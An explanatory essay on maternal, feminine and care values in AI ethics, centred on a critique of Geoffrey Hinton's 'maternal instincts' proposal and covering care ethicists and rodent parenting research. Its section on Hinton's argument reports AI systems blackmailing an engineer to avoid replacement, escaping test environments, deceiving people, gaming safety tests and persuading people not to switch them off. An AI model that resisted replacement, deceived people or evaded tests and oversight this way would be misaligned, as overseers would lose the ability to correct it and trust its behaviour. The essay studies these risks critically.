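# Maternal and gendered values in machine ethics and AI governance

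## What are maternal, feminine and care values?

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning pioneer of neural networks, told an industry conference in Las Vegas that developers should build "maternal instincts" into AI systems. He argued that these "AI mothers" would still care about people after becoming far more intelligent than them, and he based the idea on the control a baby has over its mother, according to Egan in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*.

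Hinton repeated the proposal at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife in October 2026, where he told his audience to think of AI systems as mothers and not as ridiculous assistants, as Magdaleno (2026) reported in *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*. His is one of several proposals to bring values long associated with women into the making and control of AI. Other people want companies and governments to run AI by an ethics of care, or want women to hold more of the power over it.

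Feminine values, in these debates, are the traits and priorities that a culture associates with women. The philosopher Alison Jaggar drew up a well-known list, reproduced in an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Ethics*, in which interdependence, community, connection, emotion and peace are feminine, and independence, autonomy, reason and war are masculine. Jaggar was describing how western culture views the sexes, and she objected that western ethics overrates the masculine traits. Maternal values are narrower because they concern raising children. Care values concern the needs of anyone who depends on someone else, whether an infant, a patient or an old man, and need not be connected to women.

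### Alignment and machine ethics

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend, or what is good for people. Machine ethics is the study of which moral values machines should act on and how to give them those values. The two overlap because aligning a system requires some standard to align it to. Developers typically train a chatbot on a large body of text and then reward the answers that human raters prefer, or that fit a written set of principles. Picking the raters or writing the principles is an ethical choice, even if the people doing it don't describe it that way.

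The two aims joined by "or" in the definition of alignment can conflict, since a person may intend something that is bad for him. An obedient assistant will help him do it, while a system that aims at his good may refuse or try to talk him out of it. Hinton prefers mothers to assistants as a model for AI partly for this reason, and he accepts that this means less human control. TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes him as saying that "an assistant is someone you can fire" and "you can't fire your mother". The conflict is most serious with superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task, because people might be unable to correct such a system if it had a mistaken idea of their good.

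### Gilligan against Kohlberg

The idea of a distinct ethic of care predates these worries and came out of a dispute in developmental psychology. Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist, held that moral reasoning develops through six stages. A young child obeys to avoid punishment (stage one) and then learns to trade favours (stage two). Adolescents first seek approval by being a good boy or a nice girl (stage three) and later come to respect duty, law and authority (stage four). Adults may then see society as a contract that leaves people free so long as they harm nobody (stage five), and finally judge by universal principles of justice and human dignity they have chosen for themselves (stage six). In the studies his former student Carol Gilligan knew best, women rarely got past stage three, while men routinely reached stage four and even five.

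In the book *In a Different Voice*, Gilligan (1982) argued that the scale was at fault. She said psychologists had equated maturity with separation from other people, so a woman who reasoned about her ties to others seemed immature. In an essay of the same title, Gilligan (1985) traced this view of maturity to Luther, who rejected a self that others had defined and announced "Here I stand". In an interview, Gilligan (2018) recalled that she started from the thought that "what the field of psychology presents as the truth is a voice", and that the way to show this was to introduce a different one.

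Gilligan's best-known illustration compares how two children, Jake and Amy, answered researchers who asked whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug that would save his dying wife, because the druggist is charging too much for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* describes Jake as treating the question like a math problem. He reasons that life outranks property, so Heinz should steal the drug, and that any reasonable person would agree. Amy thinks Heinz should not steal it, because he might go to prison and leave his wife with no one to look after her. She expects that the druggist would change his mind if someone explained the situation properly. Jake's answer fits the upper stages of Kohlberg's scale. Amy's looks evasive on that scale, but she takes into account, as Jake does not, that the wife will still be ill in the weeks after the theft.

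Gilligan called Jake's way of reasoning a morality of rights and Amy's a morality of responsibility. She first heard the second "voice" in a study of twenty-nine women who were deciding whether to have an abortion. She sorted their reasoning into three levels. At the lowest level a woman thinks mainly of herself, at the next she thinks mainly of others, and at the highest she combines her own interests with theirs. Self-sacrifice therefore belongs to the middle level. Popular accounts of "feminine" ethics often miss this, and an engineer who wanted to build a machine that cares only for others might miss it too.

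A study of twenty-nine women and no men can show that a way of reasoning exists, but not that it is specific to women. Gilligan described the difference as one of theme rather than gender, and the current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Ethics* notes that the women in her studies were as likely to reason from justice as from care. By 2023 she was describing care as a "human voice", in contrast to a "patriarchal" one. Psychologists have argued since the book came out about whether the sexes differ measurably in their use of care reasoning.

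### Noddings, Ruddick and Held

Nel Noddings, a philosopher of education, developed a similar moral theory in *Caring* (1984). She began from a relation between two people, the "one-caring" and the "cared-for". The one-caring gives the other person her full attention, which Noddings calls engrossment. She takes in the other person without projecting her own wishes, and puts selfish motives aside to act. Noddings describes this as "feeling with" the other, in a passage reprinted in the textbook chapter *Feminist Ethics*. She rejected universal principles as guides to action because she thought no principle could cover the particulars on which good care depends.

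Noddings also thought that real care requires an actual encounter, so good will towards humankind in general does not count. She later accepted a stronger duty to care about distant people, but still thought that nobody can care for everyone. A superintelligence that mothered a whole species would have to care for every member of it. But Noddings was writing about creatures with one body and limited attention, and a machine that can hold a million conversations at once might escape the limit, if it can care at all.

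The philosopher Sara Ruddick moved the discussion from caring in general to raising children. She published an article called "Maternal Thinking" in 1980 and a book of the same name in 1989. Ruddick considers mothering a practice, meaning a collective activity defined by its aims. Those aims come from a child's three demands on whoever raises it, which are to preserve its life, foster its growth, and train it to become someone its society can accept.

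Ruddick illustrates what preservation can involve with the story of Julie, an exhausted young mother who imagines killing her baby. Horrified, Julie spends the night riding a city bus with the child in her arms, reasoning that she will do no harm while other people can see her. The story does not fit well with the idea that maternal care is instinctive, because Julie protects her daughter by putting herself under observation, which is more like an engineering safeguard than a tender impulse.

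Fostering growth means helping a child develop without deciding in advance how its life should go. Training for acceptability can conflict with this, since a mother may think her society's standards are bad and refuse, for example, to prepare her son for military service. Ruddick held that all this work depends on "attentive love", the ability to see a child as it is rather than as one would like it to be. She drew more on literature than on psychology, so her book is better read as an account of what mothering requires than as a survey of what mothers do.

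Hinton's proposal matches the preservation and growth parts of Ruddick's scheme. He fears human extinction, and at a talk in Toronto he showed a slide stating that a maternal AI would want humans "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. Social training is harder to apply to AI. Human mothers prepare children to join an existing society of adults, but it is unclear whose standards an AI mother would be preparing adults to meet.

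Virginia Held, another philosopher, extended the argument to politics. Much of western moral and political theory uses a contract between free, equal and self-interested parties as its model, but Held observed that few human relationships fit it. Parents and children, or doctors and patients, differ greatly in power and knowledge, and nobody chooses their mother. She proposed the relation between a "mothering person" and a child as a rival model, and asked how society might look if people took it as the pattern for good relationships. Her proposal is relevant to superintelligence because a contract does little to protect a party that can neither enforce the terms nor walk away.

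Held conceded that the relation at the centre of her model, between a mothering person and a child, can be more oppressive than one between contractors, partly because abuses of power within it are harder to recognise. She therefore kept respect for everyone's rights as a "moral minimum" on which care builds. An example from the philosopher Sandra Lee Bartky shows why that minimum matters. Teresa Stangl, the wife of the commandant of the Treblinka death camp, was horrified by what her husband did but went on tending him dutifully, even lovingly. An AI system with unlimited care for its user and no regard for anyone else's rights could likewise go on helping a user who harms others.

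Other philosophers have since applied the ethics of care to welfare policy and international relations, and the political theorist Joan Tronto divided care into phases that include the response of the person who receives it. Some authors define care as a practice, and others as a virtue or a motive. They all start from relationships, dependence and meeting needs, whereas other theories start from impartial rules or total welfare.

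### What "maternal" can mean

The word "maternal" can carry three separate claims, and each calls for different evidence.

Some writers use these terms to mean values that women have by nature. This is a form of gender essentialism, the view that women and men have different natures that fix their values or abilities. Some early socialist movements in Europe praised women as innately gentle, loving and spiritual, and in the 1970s the radical feminist Mary Daly urged women to embrace their emotionality and their capacity to give birth as essential to their nature. Other feminists have long rejected this view. Mary Wollstonecraft wrote in 1792 that she would "deny the existence of sexual virtues", and John Stuart Mill attributed women's reputation for goodness to the training in self-sacrifice that society imposed on them. The idea of a "maternal instinct" is disputed in the same way. Harrison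 Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, quotes the journalist Chelsea Conaboy, who calls the idea of a tenderness ready-made in women's biology "relatively modern" and "pernicious". Whether such a tenderness exists is a question for biologists and psychologists.

Ruddick claimed instead that the work of mothering teaches certain values to whoever does it. She counted as a mother any person, man or woman, who takes responsibility for children's lives and spends a significant part of his or her working life looking after them. An obituary, *Sara Ruddick, 1935–2011*, credits her with revaluing maternity "without recourse to biology, essentialism or romanticism". The host of a radio interview, Focus 580's *Maternal Thinking*, described her general thesis as the idea that an activity produces a certain way of thinking in the people who practice it. If Ruddick is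 right, a father who does the daily work will come to think maternally, and a woman who has never raised a child may not. Researchers could test this by comparing people before and after years of such work.

Some feminists also criticize Ruddick's claim. *Mothers, Birthgivers, and Peacemakers*, a critical study of her book, objects that she makes mothering look free of gender and so portrays mothers as more autonomous than they are. Held's position was somewhere between Ruddick's and the essentialists'. She thought that men can and should be mothering persons, but that pregnancy and birth may still give women a different sense of a child's preciousness.

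A writer can also use the mother as the most familiar example of care while claiming only that care matters, whoever gives it. Michael Slote and Daniel Engster have built theories of care that are largely neutral about gender. Eva Feder Kittay writes of "dependency workers", a term that covers a paid nurse or a son looking after his ageing father as well as a mother. The claim that care matters, whoever gives it, is a moral one, so no discovery about women's or men's brains would refute it.

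Speakers easily move from one of these claims to another. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, presented Hinton as wanting to give AI the qualities of "traditional femininity", but in the remarks she quotes, he mentions mothers and babies, not femininity. Egan reported that Hinton attributed mothers' devotion to social pressure as well as instinct. His proposal requires a stronger being to put a weaker one's needs first, and it could be sound even if women had no special gift for doing so.

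### One request and three answers

A hypothetical case shows how an answer that starts from care differs from other answers. A woman has taken an antidepressant for two years. It leaves her feeling flat, and one night she asks an AI system to help her stop. Stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms, and her depression may return.

A system that follows rules applies the rule that covers her request. If its makers have told it never to help a user depart from a prescription, it declines and sends her to her doctor. If they have instead told it to respect the informed choices of competent adults and never to deceive them, which is closer to Immanuel Kant's ethics, it explains how people stop and what the risks are, and leaves the decision to her. Under either rule, any competent adult who makes the same request gets the same treatment, so she can predict the answer and an outsider can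 check it.

A system that maximises welfare estimates how everyone affected would fare after each possible answer and picks the answer with the best expected result. Suppose it counts a relapse as a loss of 10 and continued side effects as a loss of 2. If it simply tells her how to stop, it estimates a 40% chance of relapse, for an expected loss of 4. If it helps her plan a gradual reduction with her doctor, the chance is 25% and the expected loss is 2.5 (leaving aside the side effects in the meantime). If it persuades her to stay on the drug, the chance is 10%, and the expected loss is 1 for the relapse plus 2 for the side effects, or 3. So it helps with the gradual reduction. But if the side effects count for only 1, the expected loss from staying on the drug falls to 2, and the system should try to talk her out of stopping. Her own decision matters to the system only through its effects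 on how she and others fare.

A system that acts on an ethics of care first finds out about her situation, including how the flatness affects her, why she wants to stop now, and who would notice if she got worse. Its advice depends on her replies. If her partner mocks her for taking pills, the drug may not be the main problem. If she has raised the side effects with her doctor twice and nothing has changed, the most useful help may be to write down with her what she will say at the next appointment. The system would also ask her some weeks later how she was getting on.

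All three systems might recommend a gradual reduction under a doctor's supervision, but they differ in what would change that recommendation. The care-based answer is the flexible one, which is also its weakness. Critics such as the philosopher James Rachels have complained that an ethic without a decision procedure gives no concrete guidance. Two developers who both believed in care could train their systems to answer this woman quite differently, and an auditor would struggle to say which was wrong.

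The case also shows a difference between care and mothering. A mother who gives antibiotics to a two-year-old does not wait for his consent. A system modelled on the mother of a small child might treat the woman's request as a sign of need, like a baby's cry, rather than as a decision. Disability theorists have made a related complaint that care ethics attends too much to the carer. They prefer a model of "attendant services", in which the disabled person directs the help. Diemut Bubeck, a philosopher of care, defines care as meeting needs that a person cannot possibly meet for herself, and she calls help for someone who could manage alone a service. When Hinton compares people to a baby, he takes for granted how far they would need care in Bubeck's sense from a superintelligence and how far they would need only a service.

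### Where gender can enter AI

Arguments about "maternal AI" or "feminine AI" may concern any of four things. One is the system's dispositions, meaning how it tends to act, which is what Hinton's proposal is about. Another is its persona, meaning the name, voice and manner its makers give it. A company can give a shopping assistant a woman's name and a soothing voice but train it only to sell shoes. It could also build a system that has a deep concern for its users' welfare but communicates in plain text and has no gender.

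The other two concern the people who govern AI, whether in companies or in public office. One is which moral theory they work from, such as an ethics of care, a code of rights or a calculation of costs and benefits. The other is what proportion of them are women. Neither determines the other, so a board made up entirely of men could apply an ethics of care.

Someone who believes that women are naturally more caring will expect government to become more caring if more women govern. Elizabeth Cady Stanton made this kind of argument in the nineteenth century. She thought women's morals were superior to men's, whatever the source of the difference, and wanted women in public life for the public's benefit. Without a belief of this kind, women's power has to be justified on other grounds, such as fairness, and caring machines need a separate justification.

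Fei-Fei Li's reply to Hinton at the Las Vegas conference shows that these questions can have very different answers. Li, a leading AI researcher who runs World Labs, told CNN that his was "the wrong way to frame it". Speaking "as a mother, as an educator and as an inventor", she called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

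## Why does Geoffrey Hinton want AI to be like a mother, and does his argument hold?

Hinton wants AI systems to resemble mothers because he expects them to become too intelligent for people to control by force. He thinks people will then survive only if the systems care about them. He has made the case in talks and interviews since August 2025 and has added to it along the way. Put together, his statements form an argument in seven steps:

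1. AI systems will become much more intelligent than people.
2. Any capable AI agent, meaning a system that pursues goals by acting on its own, will acquire two subgoals: to stay alive and to gain more control.
3. Attempts to keep such systems submissive will therefore fail.
4. The only known case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.
5. Developers should therefore build AI systems that have a mother's concern for people.
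6. A system with that concern will not want to remove it, even if it can rewrite its own code.
7. Only systems of this kind could protect people from rogue AI systems that lack the concern.

Hinton's argument gives good reason to want a superintelligence to be benevolent, but much weaker reason to think that motherhood is the only model for such a system or that people would control a system built on that model.

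### From Las Vegas to Vienna

Hinton had already made most of the argument in his August 2025 keynote at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. Rogelberg reported that he named the two subgoals, called mother and baby "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, and predicted that most AI mothers would keep their instinct because "they don't want us to die". Shibu (2025) reported in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Says Artificial Intelligence Needs Programming With ‘Maternal Instincts’* that Hinton also admitted he did not know how to build such a system, but urged researchers to work on it.

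Hinton gave more detail in two lectures that appeared online in January 2026. In Hobart, Australia, he said a baby gets its way because evolution has made its crying unbearable to its mother and her hormones reward her for looking after it, according to *AI and Our Future* (2026), a summary on the website Stellar Moments. At Queen's University, he added that good AI mothers would have to police bad AI systems because people could not. He also conceded that his proposal "is not very good", according to the same website's *Living with Alien Beings* (2026).

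At the DiscoveryX conference in Toronto in April 2026, Hinton said that people must make AI systems care more about humans than about themselves. He called the idea "the best I can do here, so far", BetaKit reported. At the Sana Summit, which Fortune (2026) covered in June, he made it part of a wider argument about what kind of beings people are creating.

By the time Hinton returned to Ai4 in August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that some of their models had escaped from test environments and hacked into other systems. Hinton now stressed that time was limited. He said developers might still be able to make AI benevolent "because we're still in control" (quoted in Egan, *Godfather of AI*).

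In October Hinton told *The Telegraph* that humanity would be "toast" unless AI cared about people, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026). In the same interview he asked whether very intelligent machines might deserve rights, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to make them put themselves last. The next day, at the Starmus festival in Tenerife, he gave his fullest account of why an AI mother would not remove her own concern for people.

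Three days later, on 23 October, Hinton gave the Gödel Lecture in Vienna. Its host had promised "a way of reframing the problem" of living with superintelligent AI (TU Wien Informatics, *#LiveStream*, 2026). The reframing was familiar by then, but he also suggested how developers might start to produce a caring system.

### Will AI outthink people and escape their control?

In what follows, an objection without a critic's name attached is original to this account.

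Hinton expects digital systems to overtake people because they can share what they learn. Ten thousand copies of a neural network can each study a different part of the internet and then average the changes to their connection strengths, the numbers in which a network stores its knowledge, so that every copy benefits from what the others have read. He said in Hobart that two copies can exchange a billion bits this way, while a human sentence carries about a hundred. In Vienna he called ten years a good estimate for when superintelligence will arrive, according to Krone's *KI-Pionier*.

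Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute, argues that computing infrastructure may reach physical limits before it can support a superintelligence. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that all of Hinton's predictions have proved wrong and that no research supports his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction. Hinton replied that nobody would board a bus that had a 10% chance of crashing, according to Ajker Patrika, a Bengali-language outlet that relayed his interview with *The Guardian*.

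Huang is right that the estimate is not a measurement, and Hinton uses it mainly to convey that the risk is serious. But the case for benevolent AI does not depend on that number or any particular date. If Dettmers is right that physical limits will slow progress, developers will have more time to make AI safe. Those limits would defeat the argument only if they kept AI from ever far surpassing people.

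The claim about subgoals does not require AI systems to lust for power. An agent managing a warehouse with instructions to cut costs cannot cut anything after someone switches it off, and it can cut more if it also controls purchasing. In his January lectures, Hinton cited an experiment in which an AI system read fake company emails indicating that it might be replaced. It also had information that an engineer was having an affair, and it produced a plan to blackmail him.

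By August 2026, cases had occurred outside such simulations. Egan reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had revealed that Anthropic's most advanced model had, without prompting, used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code. Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", told Egan that the OpenAI and Anthropic agents that had escaped were "amoral" rather than evil and were "just trying to complete their goals". That supports Hinton's point, since he argues that an AI needs only ordinary goals to develop the two subgoals.

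These incidents show that current systems sometimes deceive people or break rules to finish a task, but not that *any* capable agent will seek control. How much an agent could gain from power depends on its goal, and an agent with a small task and a deadline could gain little.

A caring system would also have the subgoals of staying alive and gaining control, because a mother who is dead or powerless cannot protect her child. Hinton's proposal would change what a superintelligence does with its power without making it less powerful.

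Hinton gives several reasons why people could not keep a superintelligence submissive. Shibu reported his claim that it could manage people as easily as an adult manages a three-year-old by promising candy. It would also have ways around any attempt to subdue it, according to eWeek's *Godfather of AI Proposes Maternal Programming Amid Dire Warnings for Humanity*. At Queen's University, Hinton argued that an off switch would not help because the system could persuade the person next to the switch not to use it. He gave the invasion of the US Capitol in January 2021 as an example of what someone could bring about just by talking, without going there.

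Safety tests might not reveal the danger either. At Starmus, Hinton spoke of a "Volkswagen effect", named after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests. A system that detects a test may change its behaviour to pass, ABC Color reported.

These are good arguments against relying on locks, switches and supervision, but they do not apply to a system that wants to obey. Hinton said in Hobart that a superintelligent assistant would soon realise that everything works better without the boss. The assistant would act on that only if it cared more about things working well than about obeying the boss.

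If developers can give a machine a lasting concern for people, they may also be able to give it a lasting willingness to accept correction. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, listed both empathy and subservience to humans among the guardrails he would build into AI, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. Hinton can still argue that an obedient superintelligence is only as safe as the person who commands it, which is a reason to prefer care to obedience but does not prove that obedience is impossible.

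### Is the baby the only case?

Less knowledgeable people often control more knowledgeable ones. Voters know less about interest rates than central bankers do, but they can vote out the government that appoints the bankers. Shareholders who could not run a company can dismiss its managers. These arrangements are far from perfect, because managers and officials can hide what they are doing and serve their own interests. Economists call this the principal-agent problem and have proposed remedies such as audits and pay that depends on results.

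Hinton could fairly reject these examples. Voters and shareholders have courts and police to back them up, and they can hire rival experts to check what they are told. They also have roughly the same kind of mind as the people they oversee. A superintelligence might outwit the courts and the rival experts too. Shareholders can dismiss a manager, much as Hinton says people can fire an assistant, but he thinks no one will be able to fire a superintelligence.

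Pets are a better counterexample. A cat that wakes its owner at five in the morning usually gets fed, although the owner is far more intelligent, belongs to another species, and has no legal duty to get up. LeCun made a related point in his reply to Hinton. He said the drives evolution gave parents have the side effect of making people and many other animals protect and befriend helpless or cute creatures of other species, even ones they might otherwise eat.

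The example of pets partly supports Hinton's argument because it shows that care can cross from one species to another, which the example of a mother and baby cannot show. But owners also neuter their pets, keep them indoors and have them put down when treatment costs too much, and most animals never become pets. Hinton told his audience at Starmus that people deny chickens rights because they think themselves more intelligent, which is a discouraging precedent for humans living alongside a superintelligence.

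Hinton describes a mother and her baby as the only example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. That is too strong if control means getting the more intelligent being to do something for you. It is more plausible that no other familiar relationship so regularly leads a far more capable party to put a weaker one's survival first when the weaker one cannot force it to. Even if that is true, developers need not copy the relationship. They could design an arrangement that evolution never produced, and the lack of a natural precedent does not show that it would fail.

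### How much does a baby control?

A baby's crying has a strong influence on when its mother pays attention, but the baby has very little influence on her plans. She decides how to respond to the crying, what the baby eats, where it lives and which doctor it sees. If it screams during a vaccination, she holds it still. The baby cannot give her instructions or replace her with a better mother.

The baby's influence over its mother comes from evolution, which shaped her response long before the baby was born, and from society, which reinforces it. Hinton himself mentioned both instinct and social pressure. In his proposal, developers would shape the AI's response instead of evolution. People would therefore have most of their control before the system became superintelligent, when they decided what it would care about. Afterwards they would be in the baby's position, and the system would face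 no social pressure from others of equal intelligence unless other AI systems provided it.

The difficulty, as a commentator called Dany put it, is that caring about someone does not mean obeying them. Sina's *图灵奖和诺奖双料得主辛顿绝望改口* (2026), an unsigned Chinese article that collects reactions to Hinton, gives the example of a mother who thinks motorcycles are dangerous and forbids her child to go out. An AI mother might restrict adults in the same way.

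Hinton's argument therefore shifts between control and care. He introduces the baby as an example of control, but he wants AI to care for people, and he accepts that you cannot fire your mother. The argument would be stronger without the word "control". The mother and baby would then be an example of a much more capable being reliably looking after one that has no power over it. Such care might keep humanity alive, but humanity would no longer be in charge.

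### How would anyone build an AI mother?

In Vienna, Hinton criticised how developers now train AI. He said they train it on everything, so a system can take on all sorts of personalities, including a psychopath's. They then use human raters' preferences to suppress the bad tendencies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. He compared this to putting a nice coat of paint on a rusty car, according to News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* (2026).

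Under Hinton's approach, people would in effect have to raise the AI before it could look after them like a mother. Developers would begin with carefully chosen examples of good behaviour and show the system bad behaviour only once it had learned enough to recognise it as bad. Hinton thought this would require either companies with highly principled leaders, perhaps like Anthropic, or state regulation.

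Teaching AI to tell right from wrong is a more definite suggestion than giving it maternal instincts, but it leaves out the hardest part, which is making AI put human welfare above all its other goals, as Hinton wants. A system can recognise bad behaviour and still engage in it, just as a fraudster usually knows what fraud is. Researchers have no reliable way to make a superintelligent system consistently put human safety first, as IBTimes UK notes.

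Some engineers think the idea is a mistake. Brendan O'Donoghue, whom Sina quotes, says that machines do not care and that people should stop describing them as if they were human. For human survival, however, it does not matter whether a system feels anything, as long as it reliably acts to protect people, even when that conflicts with its other goals.

### Would an AI mother keep her concern?

A superintelligence could probably rewrite its own code, so it might delete whatever concern its makers had given it. At Starmus, Hinton answered this objection with the example of a tired mother. She may want to sleep when her baby cries, but she would not want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer without it.

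The reasoning is sound for one kind of goal. An agent that considers changing its goals has to judge the change by its current goals. Suppose a system's goal is human welfare, and it expects welfare to reach 90 on a scale of 100 if it keeps the goal but only 20 if it deletes the goal. By its current standard 90 is better than 20, so it keeps the goal. The altered system might rate 20 as acceptable, but that gives the current system no reason to make the change.

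Now suppose training has produced something more like an aversion to human complaints. The system expects 30 units of discomfort if it keeps the aversion and none if it deletes it. Its only aim is to reduce this discomfort, so it deletes the aversion. Alternatively, it could keep the aversion and stop the complaints by sedating the people who make them.

A human mother is distressed by her baby's crying and also cares about the baby, but she could feel one without the other. She might gladly take a pill that made the crying less painful, as long as she still woke up to feed the baby. In Hinton's account, the baby has power over its mother mainly because she cannot bear the sound of its crying, but she refuses to change herself because she cares about the baby. If developers copied only the distress, they would have no reason to expect an AI mother to keep that distress.

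Another objection, from Sina's article, is that an AI system has no hormones or body to anchor its care, so it might treat the care as redundant and remove it while redesigning itself. But the system would need some other goal by which to judge the care redundant. The objection is serious if care is one drive among several and a stronger drive conflicts with it. Hinton means to rule that out by demanding that AI care more about people than about itself.

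Even a genuine concern could change without the system choosing to change it, just as a brain injury could change a mother's love for her child however much she wanted to keep it. A company might retrain the system to make it more profitable, or the system might introduce errors when making new versions of itself. Its understanding of "welfare" might also gradually change while it believed that its goal had stayed the same.

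The reasoning about self-modification also applies to bad goals. A system with a slightly mistaken idea of what is good for people would defend it as firmly as the right one, and might resist developers who tried to correct it. If Hinton is right that an AI mother would keep her concern for people, it becomes more important for developers to get that concern right the first time.

### Protection from rogue AI

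Hinton said in 2025 only that most AI mothers would want to keep their maternal instinct, and a careless or malicious developer might build a system that never had it. He therefore needs to explain what would protect people from AI systems without the instinct. In Toronto he said that only caring AI systems would protect people from rogue ones, BetaKit reported. In Vienna he said more cautiously that people probably could not control a superintelligence that lacked concern for them, but that the other superintelligent mothers perhaps could, according to Krone.

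This would work only if the caring systems were strong enough. Hinton himself gave a reason to doubt that they would be when he discussed AI cyberattacks at Ai4 in August 2026. He acknowledged the view that defenders may have more resources, but Egan quotes him as saying "the attacker only needs to be successful once", while the defender has to succeed every time. A system that cares about people would also be at a disadvantage against one that does not, because it would have to avoid harming bystanders and its opponent could take them hostage.

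The word "only" also depends on the claim that a superintelligence will not reliably obey people. If developers could build one that did, people could instruct it to guard them against rogue systems, and it would not need maternal feelings towards them.

### Whose mother would it be?

A mother does not usually care for all children equally. If she has one life jacket and two children are in the water, she will throw it to her own. Sina's article explains this favouritism by kin selection, the theory that natural selection can favour helping relatives because they share the helper's genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton expressed the idea in 1964 as a rule, in which a tendency to help can spread if

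r × B > C

Here B is the benefit to the recipient and C is the cost to the helper, both measured in offspring. Their relatedness, r, is 0.5 for a mother and her child. Natural selection therefore favours a mother giving up one future child (C = 1) only if her existing child has more than two extra offspring as a result (B > 2). According to the article, people and computers share no genes, so r is zero and an AI system has no inner reason to make sacrifices for people.

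Hamilton's rule, however, describes which tendencies natural selection will spread, and developers can train a system to behave in ways that natural selection would not favour. The rule would become more relevant if AI systems copied themselves and competed for computing power without human oversight. Systems that used no resources to care for people would then have more for making copies, and might eventually outnumber the caring ones.

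Favouritism is a harder problem for Hinton than genetics, because developers would have to decide whose mother an AI system would be. He usually speaks of AI caring about "us". He also hopes that countries will share methods for making AI benevolent because, as he said at Queen's University, neither the Chinese Communist Party nor Donald Trump wants to lose power to a machine. In Vienna he added that countries could share these methods without revealing how their most intelligent systems work.

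That is a plausible basis for cooperation against an AI takeover. But two governments could still use the same method to build different systems, one that puts Chinese citizens first and one that puts Americans first. Each system might care for its own side as a good mother would, and mothers will do things for their own children that they wouldn't do for a stranger's.

Giving every person a separate AI mother would multiply the conflicts. A dispute between neighbours over a fence could become a dispute between two superintelligences, each devoted to one of the neighbours.

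A single AI mother of everyone would have no favourites, but her billions of children would want incompatible things. Suppose two countries depend on a river that no longer carries enough water for both. She could love both populations equally and still not know how to share the water. She could divide it equally, give more to the country in greater need, honour an old treaty, or choose the division that produces the most welfare overall. Each option follows a different principle of justice, and people disagree about which is right.

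Human mothers also use principles to settle conflicts, such as when two children want the same toy. But they know both children well, and the children will one day be adults who can argue with them as equals. An AI mother that gave everyone's interests equal weight would act much like the welfare-maximising system in the antidepressant example. Developers would have to choose the AI's principles before it became too powerful to correct, and the comparison with a mother does not determine which ones they should choose.

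## Is there a maternal instinct that could be copied?

Hinton assumes that evolution gave mothers a built-in drive to put a weaker being's needs first, and that developers could give a machine something similar. Biologists have found that mammals are strongly disposed to care for infants, and in rodents they have identified many of the brain cells that produce this disposition. But animals other than mothers can have it too, and it isn't automatic. The same mouse may nurse a pup or kill it, depending on its hormones, past contact with pups and hunger.

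### How a rat becomes a mother

Most of the detailed evidence comes from rats and mice, because researchers can remove an animal's ovaries or switch off particular brain cells and watch what changes. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (Jamieson and Kohl, 2026) reviews this research. Levels of two hormones, progesterone and oestradiol, climb during pregnancy and drop sharply at birth, and the timing of these changes affects maternal behaviour. Rats without ovaries start to care for pups sooner when given oestradiol, and they need less of it after several days of progesterone. In mice, oestradiol brings on maternal behaviour within hours of a fall in progesterone, but prolonged dosing makes them worse at fetching pups and building nests.

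These hormones act on the medial preoptic area, a small region near the base of the brain. Rats with damage there stop fetching pups, grooming them and building nests, although they can still move and perceive normally. Stimulating the region electrically can make virgin females, and even males, behave like mothers. When researchers deleted the receptors for either oestradiol or progesterone from one group of cells there, female mice lost the increase in parental behaviour that pregnancy normally brings. Deleting the receptors for another hormone, prolactin, ended maternal care but left milk production intact. Oxytocin mainly helps care to begin, though popular accounts often credit it with maternal love. Mice bred without it are slow to start looking after pups, but their care is then close to normal.

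A mother rodent detects her pups by sound, smell and touch. Losing one of these senses has little effect on her response, but losing two seriously impairs it. She also finds pups rewarding. Rats will press a lever for access to pups, sometimes more often than they press it for cocaine. In virgin mice, cells that release dopamine, a chemical that helps the brain learn from rewards, are most active at the moment of contact with a pup. When researchers briefly silenced these cells during contact, the mice were worse at fetching pups afterwards.

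Research on mice partly supports Hinton's claim that a mother cannot bear her baby's crying. Pups' distress calls activate brain cells that register unpleasantness, and these cells are active while a female fetches a pup. But the calls can also be unpleasant to virgin females. Repeated contact with pups weakens this aversion while making the females better carers, so distress cannot be the only thing that drives their care.

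In mice of both sexes, a group of cells in a nearby region promotes attacks on infants. These cells and the cells that promote care in the medial preoptic area inhibit each other, so the circuit works like a switch, which mating and pregnancy help to set. *Neurobiology of Maternal Behavior in Nonhuman Mammals* reports that more than 90% of male mice will kill pups they meet one to four days after mating, yet 80% to 90% of those males can later behave as parents. *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals* (Bales, Finnerty-Haggerty and colleagues, 2026) adds that males living with a pregnant female become less aggressive to pups during the pregnancy and stop killing them after the birth.

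### Care without pregnancy

A female rat that has never been pregnant usually avoids pups at first, partly because she is wary of anything new. Moltz, Lubin and colleagues (1970) reported in *Hormonal induction of maternal behavior in the ovariectomized nulliparous rat* that if she lives with pups continuously, she begins to mother them after six or seven days on average. She then builds a nest, fetches and licks the pups, and even crouches over them in the nursing posture. A rat that has just given birth responds to her young as soon as they emerge.

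Female rats without ovaries or a pituitary gland also learn to care for pups, so the process does not need the hormones those glands make. Adult males take about seven days and juvenile females as little as one, according to *Roadmap for maternal behavior research in domestic dogs*. The review suggests that rats' initial avoidance of pups evolved because a rat that has not given birth cannot be sure the pups are related to it.

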